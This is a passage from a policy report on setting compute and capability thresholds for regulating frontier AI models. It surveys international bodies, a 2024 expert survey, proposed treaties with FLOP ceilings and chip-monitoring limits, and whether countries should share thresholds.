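| None | 4 of 4 | 3.2 | 4 |

In this example, lowering the filter to 10^25 helps more than perfecting the tests at 10^26. Even perfect tests would miss the small dangerous model, because its developer doesn't have to run them. Removing the filter would fix this, but every start-up would then have to pay for a full evaluation.

As an intermediate check before full testing, a regulator could require developers of general-purpose models above, say, 10^24 FLOP to measure loss on a shared dataset, which needs only a single pass through the text. Any model that predicted text about as well as the leading models would go on to full testing, regardless of how little compute it had used. This would catch many models whose ability comes from better pre-training but not those whose ability comes from reinforcement learning, so the regulator would also have to require a short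 set of capability tests. Specialised biology models would still need their own rule, since loss on ordinary text is not meaningful for a model trained only on protein sequences.

The design can also fail after a model has passed, because developers keep training the model after release and customers connect it to new tools. The law could require new tests after a set amount of further training, or whenever a model's general capability score rises by several points. If a model's weights are published, the developer can't know what others have added, or recall the copies if the model fails a later test. Such a model should therefore have to pass by a wider margin before release, in tests that include the kind of further training an attacker could afford.

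## Which bodies could adopt common thresholds

Two countries that use a compute filter followed by capability tests would treat a model the same way only if they counted compute alike, ran comparable tests and used the same pass mark. Standards organisations and government testing institutes can write the methods for counting compute and running tests. The OECD and the G7 can agree on what companies report, and a treaty could oblige governments to use a particular threshold. None of these bodies appears to have adopted a numerical threshold for AI yet.

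A large part of the difficulty is that few of the candidate bodies have both the United States and China as members, and most of the leading models come from those two countries.

| Body | What it can produce | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Voluntary technical standards | Member | Member |
| CEN and CENELEC | Standards that support EU law | No | No |
| Network of government AI institutes | Shared testing methods | Member | No |
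| OECD | Definitions and reporting terms | Member | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | A voluntary code of conduct | Member | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding duties on governments | Signed in 2024 | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Scientific advice and discussion | UN member | UN member |
| US–China talks | A political agreement | Yes | Yes |

### Technical definitions

ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have a joint AI committee whose members are national standards bodies. Its standards define common terms and describe how to manage AI risk. Under its risk guide, ISO/IEC 23894, each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so two companies can both follow the guide and set different thresholds.

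The committee could be more useful in standardizing how compute is counted. A standard could specify whether the total includes compute used for synthetic data, reward models and abandoned runs, without first requiring agreement on a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. ISO standards usually take about three years to write. They are voluntary but can acquire legal weight. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. It is unclear how far these rules cover models that customers use over the internet.

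CEN and CENELEC, which draw their members from 34 European countries, are writing the overdue standards for the EU's high-risk rules. These standards can explain how a provider should check its training data, but they cannot add housing to the list of high-risk uses or move the 10^25 threshold, because the AI Act leaves those decisions to the Commission and the legislators.

The nearest thing to an international testing body is a network of government AI institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its early joint statement, the network suggested comparing risks with "tolerance levels or thresholds" but left each member free to adapt risk assessments to its own rules. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, shifted their focus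 to measurement and made the UK the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and finished its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers tests that software grades. Under the guidance, evaluators should score every model by the same criteria but may vary the prompts, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is. They should also compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.

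The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. Two institutes could follow it, both find that a model answers 60% of virology questions correctly, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The guidance also excludes studies of how much a model helps people, such as the trial with 200 novices described earlier. The next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

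Agreement on pass marks looks much further off. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said in February that the American institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" and high-quality measurement science in the network. That position allows the US to share test methods but does not commit it to accepting anyone else's judgement of the results.

### The OECD consultation and the G7 code

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, cannot regulate companies, but legislators borrow its definitions. The EU Act uses its definition of an "AI system" almost unchanged, and California adapted similar wording for models in SB 53.

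The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* ran from July to October 2024 and drew 45 participants. A parallel survey went to 379 experts, of whom 166 took part. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reported both sets of results. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average |
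|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

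The experts therefore wanted harmonised thresholds but rejected a single amount of compute, which would be the easiest to harmonise. They cared more about keeping thresholds "future-proof", meaning up to date, than about making them match.

Private-sector experts and other experts disagreed about even the mildest use of compute, which is to identify models for further scrutiny. Private-sector experts gave this use an average score of −0.17, while the others gave it 0.79. In the public consultation, 26 participants wanted compute thresholds only alongside other kinds of threshold, and only one called for coordinated global harmonisation.

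These results are suggestive at best. About 61% of the experts who gave a location lived in the United States, the UK or France. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have led respondents to assume that they were.

In February 2025, the OECD and the UK institute followed up with a workshop at the Paris AI summit, where AI developers and the EU's AI Office met specialists from aviation and nuclear power. The OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes an emerging consensus on which dangers to cover: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and AI autonomy. Some participants warned against groupthink. Others objected to using one standard of evidence for every risk, since cybercrime is well documented and autonomous AI is not. The workshop did not settle which accounting and evaluation methods to use for each type of threshold. Neither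 the workshop nor the survey produced a recommended number.

The G7's 2023 code of conduct, from its Hiroshima process, sets no numerical threshold. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report voluntarily on how they follow the code. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, written for the OECD by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analyses the answers of 20 organisations. The reporting framework now has a version 2.0, according to an OECD analyst's *Projects* page.

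Common terms could be tried out quickly in this framework. Every company could be asked to report its training compute, calculated by one stated method, and the capability thresholds it uses, though a company that prefers secrecy could still decline.

### Political and treaty backing

The UN has the widest membership. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and brought together governments, technology companies, academics and civil society, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants asked for a move from abstract ethics to implementation, but it mentions no discussion of thresholds.

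A separate UN panel of 40 scientists published a preliminary report days before the meeting. Its job is to inform governments without prescribing policy, so it is unlikely to propose a threshold. But it could review how well each metric tracks danger, which would be useful to every country. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel has already noted that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, which is the central problem for anyone setting a threshold early.

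Some leaders want a stronger institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, has signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, as well as the president of the European Commission. It asks UN members to explore a body that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It doesn't specify which capabilities, or how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

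On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and a standard format for publishing results. The signatories include the UK, France, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI.

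*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak. That seems fair, because the text has no numbers, deadlines or penalties. But it says companies are to meet safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities, and that phrase may prove useful because it leaves room for one government to accept another's standards.

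The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has the only binding treaty in this group. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the United States signed it. Governments that join must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with measures that reflect the severity and likelihood of harm. The convention has no list of high-risk uses and no compute threshold, and it exempts national security. Because of its subject matter, it is better suited to a shared list of uses such as hiring and public benefits than to a rule about frontier models.

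A frontier threshold would matter most if the United States and China both accepted it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was pessimistic about that in July. Two months later, after a summit, the US announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The two presidents discussed AI again in November, when Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). To use an incident channel, the two sides would at least have to decide what counts as an incident, and they could do that without revealing how much compute any company uses.

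### Four routes to a common rule

Jurisdictions can reach a common threshold fastest by copying one another, which needs nobody's permission. The 10^26 threshold spread this way from President Biden's executive order to several US states and South Korea. But when one jurisdiction later changes its threshold, the others don't change automatically. If California adopts 10^25, New York and Illinois will keep 10^26 until their own legislators act.

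Bank regulators copy rules in a more organised way. The Basel Committee, whose members come from 28 jurisdictions including the United States and China, writes capital rules that have no legal force. Each member puts the rules into its own law, and the committee publishes reviews of how closely those laws match them.

The Basel Committee's treatment of the largest banks resembles a compute filter followed by tests. A bank with total exposures above €200 billion must report a set of indicators, such as its size and cross-border business. Regulators combine these into a score, and a bank above the cut-off must hold extra capital. They can also use their judgment to add a bank that scores below it. Bank supervisors could draw on decades of audited accounts, whereas AI regulators still lack an agreed way to count FLOP.

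Legislators can also tie one law to another. Many US states calculate income tax from the federal definition of income. Some use the federal code as it stood on a fixed date, while others follow every change automatically. California must align its recommended AI definitions with federal ones, but this is a weaker tie because the state legislature still has to act on the recommendations. An automatic tie keeps the rules identical but gives another body control over them. For example, the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise thresholds but not lower them, so if a state tied its threshold to the Act, that threshold could only go up.

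Mutual recognition lets governments keep different rules while accepting each other's work. The best model may be the OECD's system for chemicals, which dates from 1981. If a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical by the agreed methods, the other countries must accept the data, but they can still reach different decisions about the chemical. Governments also inspect the laboratories to give each other reason to trust the results.

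South Korea lets companies reuse documents from EU AI assessments. It could go further by accepting a British institute's test of a model, with the Korean ministry still deciding what duties follow. The institutes' guidance on testing could become the agreed method once it covers more than automated tests.

The remaining route is a treaty, which can contain detailed thresholds, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain industrial chemicals, such as phosgene, and international inspectors can visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. The thresholds are far lower for more dangerous chemicals.

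Changing such a treaty is slow even when the need is obvious. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but the convention's lists did not cover Novichok agents until June 2020, 27 months later. By the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls tenfold in that time. An AI treaty would need a technical body with the power to change its compute threshold, or the threshold would soon be obsolete.

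### Thresholds in the proposed treaties

Several researchers have drafted international agreements to limit AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which specify compute thresholds: *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The other four focus on how to verify an agreement and leave the threshold open.

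| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Permission or monitoring above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22, approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |

The two columns describe very different restrictions. A developer that wants to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would need a licence under Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals, but could not train it at all under the other two. The EU Act allows the training but imposes extra duties on the developer. A threshold of 10^25 therefore triggers extra duties under the EU Act, a licence requirement in two of the proposals and a ban in a third. Counting all of these as support for a common threshold of 10^25 would combine different policies.

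Scher and colleagues chose the lowest ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think guessing too high could be disastrous. They think superintelligence, AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction. Their ceiling is below the training compute of models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but the agreement would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP so that nobody could keep improving them that way.

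A fixed ceiling would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better methods, which is much more intrusive than counting FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the ceiling using broad capability tests. For example, if a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP reached a score that had previously required 10^25 FLOP, the panel could lower the ceiling accordingly. They don't trust such tests to reveal every danger, so they would use them to adjust the compute threshold but not to replace it.

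Low ceilings are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, because of its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital or a hotel from above. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the smaller site would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, 10^25 in about nine and a half months, and 10^27 in 79 years.

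A hidden site of that size could exceed the strictest proposed threshold every month without coming near the loosest. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to find groups of chips small enough to fit in an ordinary office. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part of any agreement most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

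Belfield proposes a treaty that would build on national laws. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. He compares this with the nuclear system, which links access to technology to inspections. The incentive to adopt certified rules is strong for countries that depend on imported chips but weak for any that can make their own. He also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and accepts that the plan would be much less compelling otherwise.

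None of these treaties is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for theirs. For now, the proposals are more useful as a warning to negotiators that they need to agree on what happens above a threshold before they argue about where to set it.

### Whether countries should share a threshold

Companies usually ask for common rules to save money. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for countries to align that testing. If a thorough evaluation costs $200,000 and three governments each require their own, the developer pays $600,000. Recognition of one set of results would save it $400,000. A shared compute threshold would save almost nothing by itself, because a developer can compare its compute total with three different thresholds in minutes. Calculating that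 total in three different ways would take longer, but would still cost far less than the evaluations.

The better argument for common thresholds is that one country's weak rules can endanger others. A pathogen made with a model's help can spread beyond the country that failed to test the model, and thieves can copy a model's weights from wherever security is weakest. Governments may also regulate their own developers lightly for fear of losing them to a more lenient country. A shared minimum would reduce that pressure, but it would have to cover the countries with the chips and the laboratories. An agreement without the United States or China would leave the largest gaps.

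High-risk uses mostly harm people where the software is used. If Colorado regulates software that ranks tenants and France does not, French tenants may suffer, but Coloradans lose little. Countries also differ in which institutions people need protection from. A government that worries about its border police has good reason to list migration software as high-risk, while another may already control it through other laws. A common list would help companies that sell software in more than one country, but it is needed much less than a common rule on models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

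Different thresholds can also protect against shared mistakes. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models exposed the same weakness in the thresholds used by California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, but not necessarily in the EU's, which is lower.

Once many countries have built their laws around a metric, replacing it means persuading all of them, so a bad metric can last for years. This happened in bank regulation. The first Basel rules, from 1988, treated lending to governments of OECD countries as free of risk. OECD membership was easy to check, but it was a poor proxy for whether a country could pay its debts. South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996 and asked the International Monetary Fund for a rescue less than a year later. The Basel Committee didn't agree on a replacement for this proxy until 2004.

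Defenders of harmonisation can reply that governments learn little from experiments if they can't compare the results. If South Korea, California and the EU count compute differently, for instance, a regulator can't tell whether Korea's extra conditions exempt harmless models or merely reflect a different total. This is a good reason to standardise the measurements before the thresholds. Governments could then see how many models each rule covers and which dangerous ones it misses.

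For the most severe risks, a shared minimum seems better than an identical rule everywhere. Each country would promise to examine all models above an agreed threshold, and could set a lower threshold or add more tests. Developers would still face some differences between countries, but a cautious government wouldn't have to weaken its law to join. The agreed threshold should also have an expiry date, so that a government that wants to keep it after it becomes outdated has to win a vote to do so.
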